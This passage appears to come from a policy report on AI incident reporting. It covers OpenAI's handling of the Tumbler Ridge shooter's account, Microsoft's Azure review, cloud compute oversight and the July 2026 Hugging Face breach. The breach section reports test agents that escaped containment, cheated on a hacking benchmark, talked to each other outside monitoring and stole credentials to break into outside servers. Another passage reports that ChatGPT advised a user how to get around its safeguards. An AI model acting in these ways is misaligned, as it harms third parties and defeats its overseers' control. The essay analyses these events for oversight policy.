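OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral but said it had not identified credible or imminent planning. Its threshold, as reported in The Republic, was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The families and others now suing OpenAI claim that two of the employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

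OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly on imminence, though. The attack was eight months away, and perhaps nothing in the messages suggested a date. That would make the rule itself the bigger problem. An imminence test suits a bystander who overhears someone on the way to commit a crime much better than it suits a company reading messages from someone who may be thinking about violence for months and has no reason to tell a chatbot when she will act.

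The police also knew things that OpenAI didn't. They had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms from it. A moderator could easily take a stranger's violent scenarios for fiction or venting, but a local officer reading the same messages would have known about the guns. Only OpenAI could have brought this information together, by reporting the account, because the police could not ask about an account they had never heard of.

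After OpenAI banned her account, she kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. The clinic also notes that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, only after her identity had become public. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the RCMP confirmed the contact and was reviewing her devices and online activity as part of its investigation.

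### The lawsuits in California

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, but the main attempt to hold it to account is in an American court. Families of the victims had filed seven suits in federal court in northern California, where OpenAI is based, and staff and students who were at the school filed 30 more in September 2026. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province announced its own suit on 21 September (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). By November there were 41 suits, including one from the school district.

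OpenAI first argued that British Columbia was the better place to hear the cases. The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They added that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, some families might recover little more than funeral costs. The choice of court could therefore decide how much OpenAI has to pay.

In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits, on two main grounds. One is that conversations with a chatbot deserve the same protection as books and video games under the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. The comparison is awkward here because OpenAI's staff had read the messages and banned the account, while a publisher doesn't know who reads its books or what they write in them.

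OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had cited a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argued that ChatGPT had played a similar role for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, and the analogy also has a practical weakness, because a therapist has clinical training and knows the patient, while a moderator sees text from a stranger. But the precedent shows that the law already overrides confidentiality in therapy, where people expect far more of it than they do from a chatbot.

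OpenAI also tried to keep the attacker's chat records, which run to thousands of messages, out of public view. In early December, a federal judge refused and ordered their release with most of the redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The records bear on ChatGPT's safeguards as well as the failure to warn. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* notes that, according to the magazine Mother Jones, ChatGPT had advised the attacker on how to get around those safeguards. The order doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have called the police, but it will let outsiders judge how alarming the messages were. The messages alone won't show what employees told their managers.

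### Why the two decisions differed

Anthropic and OpenAI both had information that no government had, and each decided alone what to do with it. OpenAI's threshold was a definite standard, whereas Anthropic could justify almost any choice with "where appropriate", the phrase it used in 2025 and again in 2026. Anthropic's decision to report still looks better than OpenAI's decision not to, but it was also easier to make.

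Anthropic was reporting break-ins that had already happened to victims who would want to know. If it had warned an organisation by mistake, that organisation would have wasted some time checking its systems. OpenAI would have been reporting a person for something she might do, and a mistake could have sent police to the home of a teenager who had done nothing wrong. Because the violence had not happened yet, the question of whether to report her also falls largely outside incident reporting.

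If Anthropic had stayed silent, that would also have been easier to discover, because some of the victims might have traced the intrusions themselves. OpenAI's decision not to refer the account would probably have stayed inside the company if a newspaper had not reported it. A developer that gets such a decision wrong normally faces no penalty, which weakens any argument for leaving the choice entirely to the company.

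### The case for a duty to report

The best argument for a duty to report is that OpenAI had already done most of what people fear such a duty would bring. Its software had scanned the user's private messages, its staff had read them, and the company had judged them serious enough to ban her. The ban protected OpenAI's service but did not protect the people around her. If a company monitors conversations for signs of violence, its customers give up some privacy whether or not it reports what it finds, and the public should get some safety in return.

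A legal duty would also help employees who want to report. The OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police had to persuade their leaders, who also had to consider user trust and bad publicity. With a legal standard, the employees could have argued about whether the facts met it. The company would not need to be certain before reporting, because the police could check its information against their own.

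### The case against, and the problem of false alarms

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, including violent thoughts they will never act on. If they believe the police may read those thoughts, some will stop talking about them, and others will move to models that run on their own computers, where nobody monitors what they write. A company that faces lawsuits for not reporting users, but not for reporting too many, will report too many. It would also have to decide which police to tell. ChatGPT has users in many countries, and in some of them a conversation about resisting the government could count as a threat.

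False alarms make all of this worse, because very few users are planning an attack. Suppose that a country has 10 million ChatGPT users, and that ten of them will carry out a serious attack within a year after writing about it to the chatbot. An automated detector catches nine of the ten but also flags one in every thousand harmless users by mistake, which makes about 10,000 people. Staff then read everything the detector flagged. They are worried by six of the nine attackers and by 100 of the harmless users. Only two of the attackers and five of the harmless users have written anything that suggests an attack is imminent. These numbers are all invented, but they show how much depends on where the threshold lies:

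| Whom the company refers | Attackers referred (out of 10) | Harmless people referred | Harmless people per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the detector flags | 9 | 10,000 | About 1,100 |
| Everyone who worries the staff | 6 | 100 | About 17 |
| Only those who seem about to act | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |

Referring everyone the detector flags would be indefensible, because the police would spend nearly all their time on harmless people and might start ignoring the referrals. Waiting for signs of an imminent attack, which is close to OpenAI's stated threshold, would refer almost no harmless people but would miss eight out of ten attackers. Most of the disagreement is about the middle row.

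Whether 17 harmless people per attacker is too many depends on what happens to them. That number seems acceptable for a chance to stop a massacre if a trained officer checks each name against police records and perhaps makes a phone call, but it is much harder to accept if armed officers turn up unannounced. Edelson notes that after the shooting, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress young people. The total also matters, and across ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the middle row would mean about 8,000 harmless people a year.

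A referral may also fail to stop an attack. The police already knew Van Rootselaar and had once taken guns from her home, but she still killed eight people. Seeing her messages might or might not have led them to act differently.

The risk of false alarms is a much stronger argument against automatic referral than against what the plaintiffs say should have happened. On their account, the detector had flagged her case, staff had confirmed the concern, and two reviewers wanted to call the police. A duty to report only cases that trained staff consider serious, whether or not the harm is imminent, would probably have covered hers. Such a duty would be easier to defend if referrals went to a specialist unit and the law protected companies that, in good faith, reported a harmless user or failed to report a dangerous one.

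Hindsight still makes the decision look easier than it was. OpenAI's staff may have argued over five such accounts in 2025 or five thousand, and almost all of those users may have gone on to hurt nobody. OpenAI could count the accounts, and a law could require developers to publish how many they ban for violent content, how many of those their staff review and how many they refer to the police. It could also let an independent reviewer read a sample of the cases a company decided not to refer. Both measures would intrude far less on users than a broad duty to report, and lawmakers would need the results anyway to set a reporting threshold.

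## Microsoft and the Israeli military: what a cloud provider can see of its customers

OpenAI could read what the Tumbler Ridge attacker had typed, but a cloud provider normally can't read what its customers store, or has promised not to. It may therefore learn about serious misuse from the press, as Microsoft did in August 2025, when journalists reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The case involves AI services less than storage, but it is a rare example of a large cloud provider investigating a powerful customer and then cutting off that customer's access to some services.

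### What the journalists reported

The Guardian published the investigation on 6 August with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It concerned Unit 8200, roughly Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit had moved recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank onto Azure. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Internal Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian suggested that by July 2025 the company's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft.

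Three Israeli intelligence sources said that the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said that the system had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement three months earlier that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with Azure cloud services, among other things.

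Some Microsoft employees were in a position to guess what the data was. The company's engineers had worked with the unit since about 2022 on a separate, customised area within Azure, at times in daily contact. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that officers weren't supposed to tell Microsoft's Israeli managers exactly what they were storing, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out" when an intelligence agency runs out of space for audio files. Microsoft also had a commercial reason not to ask, because the partnership was worth hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to its internal documents from 2023.

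### Why the first review found nothing

Microsoft had already looked into its work for the Israeli military that spring, after employees protested. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud that other companies supply.

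Arab News, summarising the Guardian's reporting, wrote that this conclusion had rested on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, and that executives in the United States had begun to doubt them. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), says more bluntly that the reviewers were told the least by the people who knew the most.

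On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Six weeks later Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that Microsoft had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry. The reviewers had examined business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened any of the ministry's files. They found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian, whose outside sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

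The limit Smith describes is a promise, and his wording leaves open whether Microsoft was technically able to look at the data. Some cloud customers hold their own encryption keys, so the provider has only scrambled data. Microsoft hasn't disclosed whether the ministry held its own keys. This matters for policy because even if a law made exceptions to the promise, Microsoft still couldn't read the data without the keys.

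Privacy explains only part of the failure, though. The evidence Microsoft cited in September came from its own business records, many of which must have existed in May. The journalists' documents were Microsoft's too. The first review seems to have lacked a precise allegation and a reason to doubt the people it was interviewing. IHRB gives insiders too little credit when it says that outside journalism, rather than whistleblowing, forced the company to act. Some of the reporters' sources worked at Microsoft, and somebody leaked the documents. The company's leaders learned what those people knew through the press.

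### What Microsoft did next

Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services within the terms. By then, according to press reports cited in Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* (May 2026) reports estimates that defence units had shifted a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. People in the industry believe that those companies' contracts allow the Israeli government to collect data more freely and make it harder for the companies to cancel. If so, Microsoft's suspension of the service did not stop the surveillance. Suspending a customer has much less effect when a rival will take the customer on.

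*Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (The National, 2026) reports that Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal in December 2025 for the company to assess how well its human rights checks work. The following spring, an internal team travelled to Israel. The head of Microsoft Israel and several managers in its governance department then left, amid claims that local managers had not been open with headquarters about how Israel's defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft declined to comment on a report about this in the Israeli newspaper Globes. On 7 May, the digital rights group EFF, Amnesty International and others asked the company to publish its findings.

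Microsoft published a short summary in June. It confirmed the September findings and announced five changes, among them tougher review of national security contracts before signing, an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, and a review of how the company manages security clearances abroad. The clearance review is probably more important than it sounds, since an employee with a clearance may not be free to tell headquarters what a military customer is doing. The summary omits how much data the unit stored, what was in it and who at Microsoft knew. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that it also omits the staff departures. The ministry's contract comes up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want a smaller one.

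The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an opinion piece, warns that a foreign company can now switch off part of a state's defences, and contends that Microsoft's decision had already affected Israel's signals intelligence. Someone who supports the decision could still find this worrying, because Microsoft interpreted its own terms, gathered its own evidence and chose the penalty. The ministry could argue its case only to Microsoft, and the Palestinians whose calls the unit had recorded had no formal part in the process.

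A company that enforces its terms against a government can also lose business. IHRB compares Microsoft with Anthropic, which in February 2026 refused a Pentagon demand to allow "any lawful use" of Claude because it objected to fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which effectively shut it out of military contracts until a federal court issued a temporary restraining order. To keep its contracts, a smaller supplier might have accepted the demand.

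### The proposal to give cloud providers a formal role

Microsoft kept records and enforced rules in this case, but the rules were its own. Heim and colleagues want the law to require something similar for the largest AI projects. They propose four roles, and each calls for different data:

| Role | What the provider would do | Data it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models, training data and data centres from theft and attack | Security logs of its own systems |
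| Record keeper | Keep records that connect computing use to a real customer, including for investigations after an incident | Identity and billing details, amount of computing used |
| Verifier | Check who customers are, and some of what they report about their AI systems | The same records, plus technical measurements of the hardware in use |
| Enforcer | Refuse or cut off customers who break the rules | Evidence of a violation, and the account or job to stop |

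Passing information to the authorities would be a separate duty, set by law. Cloud companies already have some duties of this kind, for example to report images of child sexual abuse.

The Azure case shows the limits of such records. A provider can see from them that a customer is storing 11,500 terabytes in the Netherlands, but not whether the data are satellite pictures or hospital scans. Checking identities would not have helped either, because Microsoft knew who the customer was. Providers can learn more about AI training without reading any content, because the amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to what the model may be able to do.

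### Counting computation without reading content

A cloud provider can observe patterns in power use and network traffic that differ between training a large model and running a finished one for the public. Training keeps thousands of chips busy at a nearly constant rate for weeks, and the chips continually exchange results with each other. Running a finished model involves many small jobs, demand that rises and falls with the time of day, and a lot of traffic to and from the internet.

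Training a model and running it for users have become harder to tell apart. Labs now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model generates huge numbers of answers, as it does when serving users, and learns from the ones that score well. A customer could also deliberately disguise its pattern of computer use. Heim and colleagues list robustness against evasion among the problems still to solve.

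To estimate the total, a provider multiplies the number of chips by the number of seconds they ran and by the useful operations each chip performs per second. Take a training run of 10^26 operations on chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 32,000 chips ≈ 7.8 million seconds, or about 90 days

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from the bill, but it has to estimate the chips' speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The estimate here assumes about 40 percent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. If this customer's chips had averaged 30 percent, the run would have used 7.5 × 10^25 operations for the same bill, and at 50 percent it would have used 1.25 × 10^26. The provider therefore might not be able to tell whether a customer near a legal threshold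 had crossed it, but it would be unlikely to mistake a run of this size for a small one.

The choice of threshold is a bigger problem. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California adopted the same threshold in a 2025 law. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that. A rule that covered only runs above 10^26 operations would therefore miss capable models.

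Regulators could lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, which 3,200 of the same chips would reach in 90 days. The rule would then catch more of the capable models, along with many ordinary ones, and it too would go out of date if developers learned to build more capable models with the same computation. It makes more sense to use computation as an easy first filter and then test the models to decide which need strict oversight.

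### Gaps between providers

A lab could rent 8,000 chips from each of four providers instead of 32,000 from one. Each provider would then count 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the total. Training one model across distant sites is slower and harder, since the chips must keep exchanging results, and each provider might notice heavy traffic to a competitor's data centre. But a lab can easily do successive stages of training in different places. Only an authority that receives records from all the providers could add them up. It would need small providers' records too, since Modal, a much smaller cloud company than the largest providers, had a part in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

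A lab that owns its data centres has no outside provider to count how much computing it uses. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing, though this would again be self-reporting. They also concede that the scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because customers could otherwise move to places with looser rules.

Even the records providers already keep can be sensitive. A log of when a lab started and finished a large run would interest its competitors. More detailed checks, such as which data a model learned from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, currently require access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which protects data even while it is being processed, will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing the rest. Letting providers read content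 would alarm many customers besides armies. Israel's justice ministry warned in 2022 that lawsuits abroad might force cloud companies to hand over its data, according to +972 Magazine, and a foreign hospital or newspaper might have the same worry.

### Models sold through a cloud platform

When a business buys access to a model such as Claude through a cloud company's platform, its requests may run on the cloud company's computers without the lab that built the model seeing them. The cloud company holds any logs, and its contract with the customer determines how long it keeps them and whether anyone may read them.

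This could leave a serious gap in incident reporting. Anthropic found the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 through its own monitoring. Had the attackers used Claude through another company's platform, detection might have depended on that company, and a reporting duty that fell only on the developer would have been of little use. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider, although they think the same four roles could help there. A law could close the gap by stating who must keep the logs, who must screen them and how quickly one company must warn the other.

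### Providers that own part of the customer

As part of their partnerships, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three cloud companies also build models that compete with those of the labs they host. A provider has a reason to be lenient with a lab it partly owns, particularly if the lab is one of its biggest customers. It may also be tempted to use its checks to learn about a competitor's plans, or to suspend a competitor sooner than it would suspend a partner.

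Heim and colleagues note that American and British competition authorities were already looking into these ties in 2024. They expect their scheme to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would apply to a few large providers and to customers whose computing jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. But in frontier AI, those are the customers the cloud companies invest in or compete with, so this is not very reassuring. It would be safer for the provider to send standard records to a public authority and let the authority decide whether to suspend a customer, with an exception for emergencies.

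### What American law requires

The United States has no general rule requiring cloud companies to find out who their AI customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a "know your customer" rule, modelled on what banks do. It would require American providers and their foreign resellers to run programmes to identify foreign customers, and to report any transaction they knew could result in a foreign customer training a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider that deliberately avoided finding out would count as knowing.

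By March 2025, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the rule's AI provisions. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal that month in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and the department does not appear to have made it final. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) also traces the rule to an order on malicious cyber activity that Trump himself issued in January 2021, so the department could probably revive at least the identity checks.

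A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that export controls did not cover computing capacity provided over the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as closing that route.

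The rule controls the chips rather than the cloud service. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provided significant computing to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

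"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is around 750 H100s. At the speed used in the earlier example, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The new rule therefore applies to far smaller customers than a training threshold of that size would. It depends on how much capacity a customer can use at once, whatever the customer does with it. It also counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one customer's work between them. A customer that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers might still stay under the limit.

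In practice, data centre operators will have to find out where their larger customers and those customers' parent companies are based. This is a kind of "know your customer" check, but it doesn't require operators to report training runs or examine what an American lab is doing. Heim and colleagues had urged the government to extend record keeping to domestic customers working at the frontier, a group that would include the labs whose agents caused the incidents of 2026.

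## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: who noticed, who knew and who could act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents were trying to cheat on the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, also took part.

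The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. OpenAI's computers had recorded the agents' reasoning as they worked, but OpenAI did not learn that it was responsible until a week after the intrusion had ended.

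### Warning signs inside OpenAI

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside the company's systems, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents are supposed to behave like hackers in such a test, so the staff may have thought the alert showed the test working normally.

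Late on 4 July the agents overloaded an internal software service until it stopped working. The next day, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. On 6 July OpenAI told the software's developer about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

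The team found a hole, closed it and warned the vendor, which was a competent response by the standards of ordinary IT security. But the sighting in May pointed to a problem with the models, which could look for another way out after the software was repaired. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the technical report, explains that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw even the breach of Hugging Face mainly as a security issue. OpenAI later came to see the breach as a case of misalignment, in which models pursue a task in ways their developers did not intend.

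OpenAI judges its own performance slightly differently in the two August documents, which were published on the same day. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it writes more frankly that they "should have".

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times investigation, which reports that two employees had also emailed top executives with a more general concern that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The Times saw the messages, so they are better evidence of deployment pressure than an anonymous recollection would be. That pressure explains only part of what happened, though, because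 the model that did most of the damage was never due for release.

### Two companies investigating one incident

The two companies learned different parts of the story at different times:

| Date in July | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Agents regain internet access without setting off a response | – |
| 11–13 | Tests continue | Agents break into production systems over a weekend; the company detects and stops them early in the new week |
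| 16 | – | Publishes a notice of the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement |
| 17 | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | Still does not know who was responsible |
| 19 | Receives an alert about a break-in to its own systems and starts stopping tests | – |
| 20 | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
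| 21 | Publicly admits that its models were responsible | Works with OpenAI on the investigation |

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with an AI system that sorts through its security alerts. It later changed its procedures so that a serious alert would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company went to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were involved. In its 16 July notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. The notice did not mention the possibility that a lab had lost control of a test.

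Neither company therefore recognised the connection when they were in contact on 17 July. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help revoke the credentials it had found. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the link when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server and an account where the agents had stored files.

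OpenAI had held much stronger evidence for more than a week. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and one agent had written "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". OpenAI used automated monitors to read such reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. Without a monitor, somebody would have needed a reason to search the records and an idea of what to search for, which the credentials eventually provided.

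Hugging Face also hadn't connected the evidence it had. It is unclear when the company found the address of OpenAI's server, or whether any of its staff recognised it before 20 July. Hugging Face had extracted indicators of compromise from its logs but included none in its notice. OpenAI could have searched its own records for a match if Hugging Face had published the name of the account where the agents stored files, or if the two companies had compared technical traces on 17 July. A private exchange would have been safer, because publishing such details can tip off an attacker.

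The delay harmed OpenAI itself. Its security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. If OpenAI had made the connection on 17 July, it might have stopped the tests before the agents read those secrets.

OpenAI saw the earliest signs, as a lab usually does, but the victim was the first to recognise an attack and stop it.

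### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI announced the connection the day after making it. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and it credited Hugging Face with having already stopped the intrusion. Both statements were accurate, but neither mentioned that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July.

The outage became public through a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August. The timeline Willison compiled from that talk includes neither the sighting in May nor the alert of 27 June. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reported both on 26 August, when OpenAI released its technical report. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting responsibility so quickly, though it may have had little choice, since Hugging Face already had the address of its server.

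Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Schneier, a security researcher, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the federal computer crime law. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI.

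*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on what the agents did rather than on how OpenAI responded, so most of the public account of who knew what inside the company comes from OpenAI itself.

### What Modal could have noticed

The agents launched much of the attack from an application hosted by Modal, a cloud company. One of Modal's customers had built the application to run code from anyone on the internet, without requiring a login. Modal says that its platform and the barriers between its customers "were not compromised in any way", and that the intruder stayed inside that customer's container, a sealed-off software environment. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters the same, as quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI agrees, but its report cites Modal's own assurance.

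Modal could not reasonably be expected to have recognised the attack from the code alone. The application existed to run strangers' code, and even a host that read every submission might have been unable to tell an intruder from a security researcher using the application as intended.

The application's connections might have looked stranger. The agents first ran code in it on 9 July and kept using it until 13 July. During that time it relayed requests to several outside services, and on 12 July it joined Hugging Face's internal company network. An application that had mostly run short tests would have little reason to do this. A host can often notice such a change without reading the traffic's contents. An alarm for each connection would be useless, because any single one would probably have looked ordinary, but it seems fair to expect an alarm for a sudden change in the overall pattern.

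Modal could also have looked for customers who were running strangers' code without requiring a login, and warned them. It says that open access is never the default, and recommends that customers require a login, restrict who connects and limit outgoing traffic. A stricter host could block most outgoing traffic from such applications until the customer asked for more, though this would somewhat inconvenience legitimate users. Modal did not say in its statement whether its own monitoring had flagged anything, or when it first learned of the intrusion. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the application and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions.

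If Modal had suspended the customer, the agents would have lost their base but could have gone on using other services. They had also stored files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". By 28 July OpenAI had found that, during the incident, its agents had used credentials exposed online to enter four accounts on four outside services. Each of these companies could have seen only part of the attack, and probably none had reason to connect what it saw with Hugging Face.

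### The commercial models that would not help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack logs, which contained more than 17,000 events, with leading commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It ran the model on its own machines, so neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials went to another company.

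Hugging Face did not name the models that had failed it, though Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* identifies the providers as OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs have a sensible reason for such filters. OpenAI says its own are meant to block potentially dangerous cybersecurity tasks before they reach the model. But a filter that looks only at the text of a request can't tell whether the sender is investigating an attack or planning one, since attackers can lie about their purpose.

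The labs were also not entirely free to loosen these filters, because the US government had been pressing them to make the filters tighter. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the Trump administration used export controls in June to block the distribution of two Anthropic models, after reports that users could get around one model's restrictions on cyber tasks. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards.

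David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, took the episode as proof that restrictions on American models only help Chinese competitors. Delangue told Forlini that defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. His business is built around open models, so he benefits if companies agree. His company's notice was more careful, stating that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advised other organisations to choose a capable model they can run themselves before an attack happens. That is good advice for a company with spare computing power and security staff, but a hospital or a small charity may have neither.

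Labs would help more organisations by verifying who the defenders are and relaxing the filters for them alone. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, complained that no frontier provider offers legitimate responders a verified way around the filters. OpenAI partly addresses this with a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models' cyber abilities. After the breach, it admitted Hugging Face to the programme and encouraged others to apply. But a company that first applies during an attack may have to wait for approval, so labs would need to approve likely victims beforehand or offer an emergency route with very quick checks.

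Nvidia responded by launching the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 companies and other organisations that promise to develop and share open security tools. Platformer considers it mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models.

### OpenAI's repairs

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that they had used to exchange messages. The company then blocked ExploitGym from running. Stopping the models took longer, even though OpenAI had complete control of them. It believed it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July, nine days after removing the accounts.

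OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

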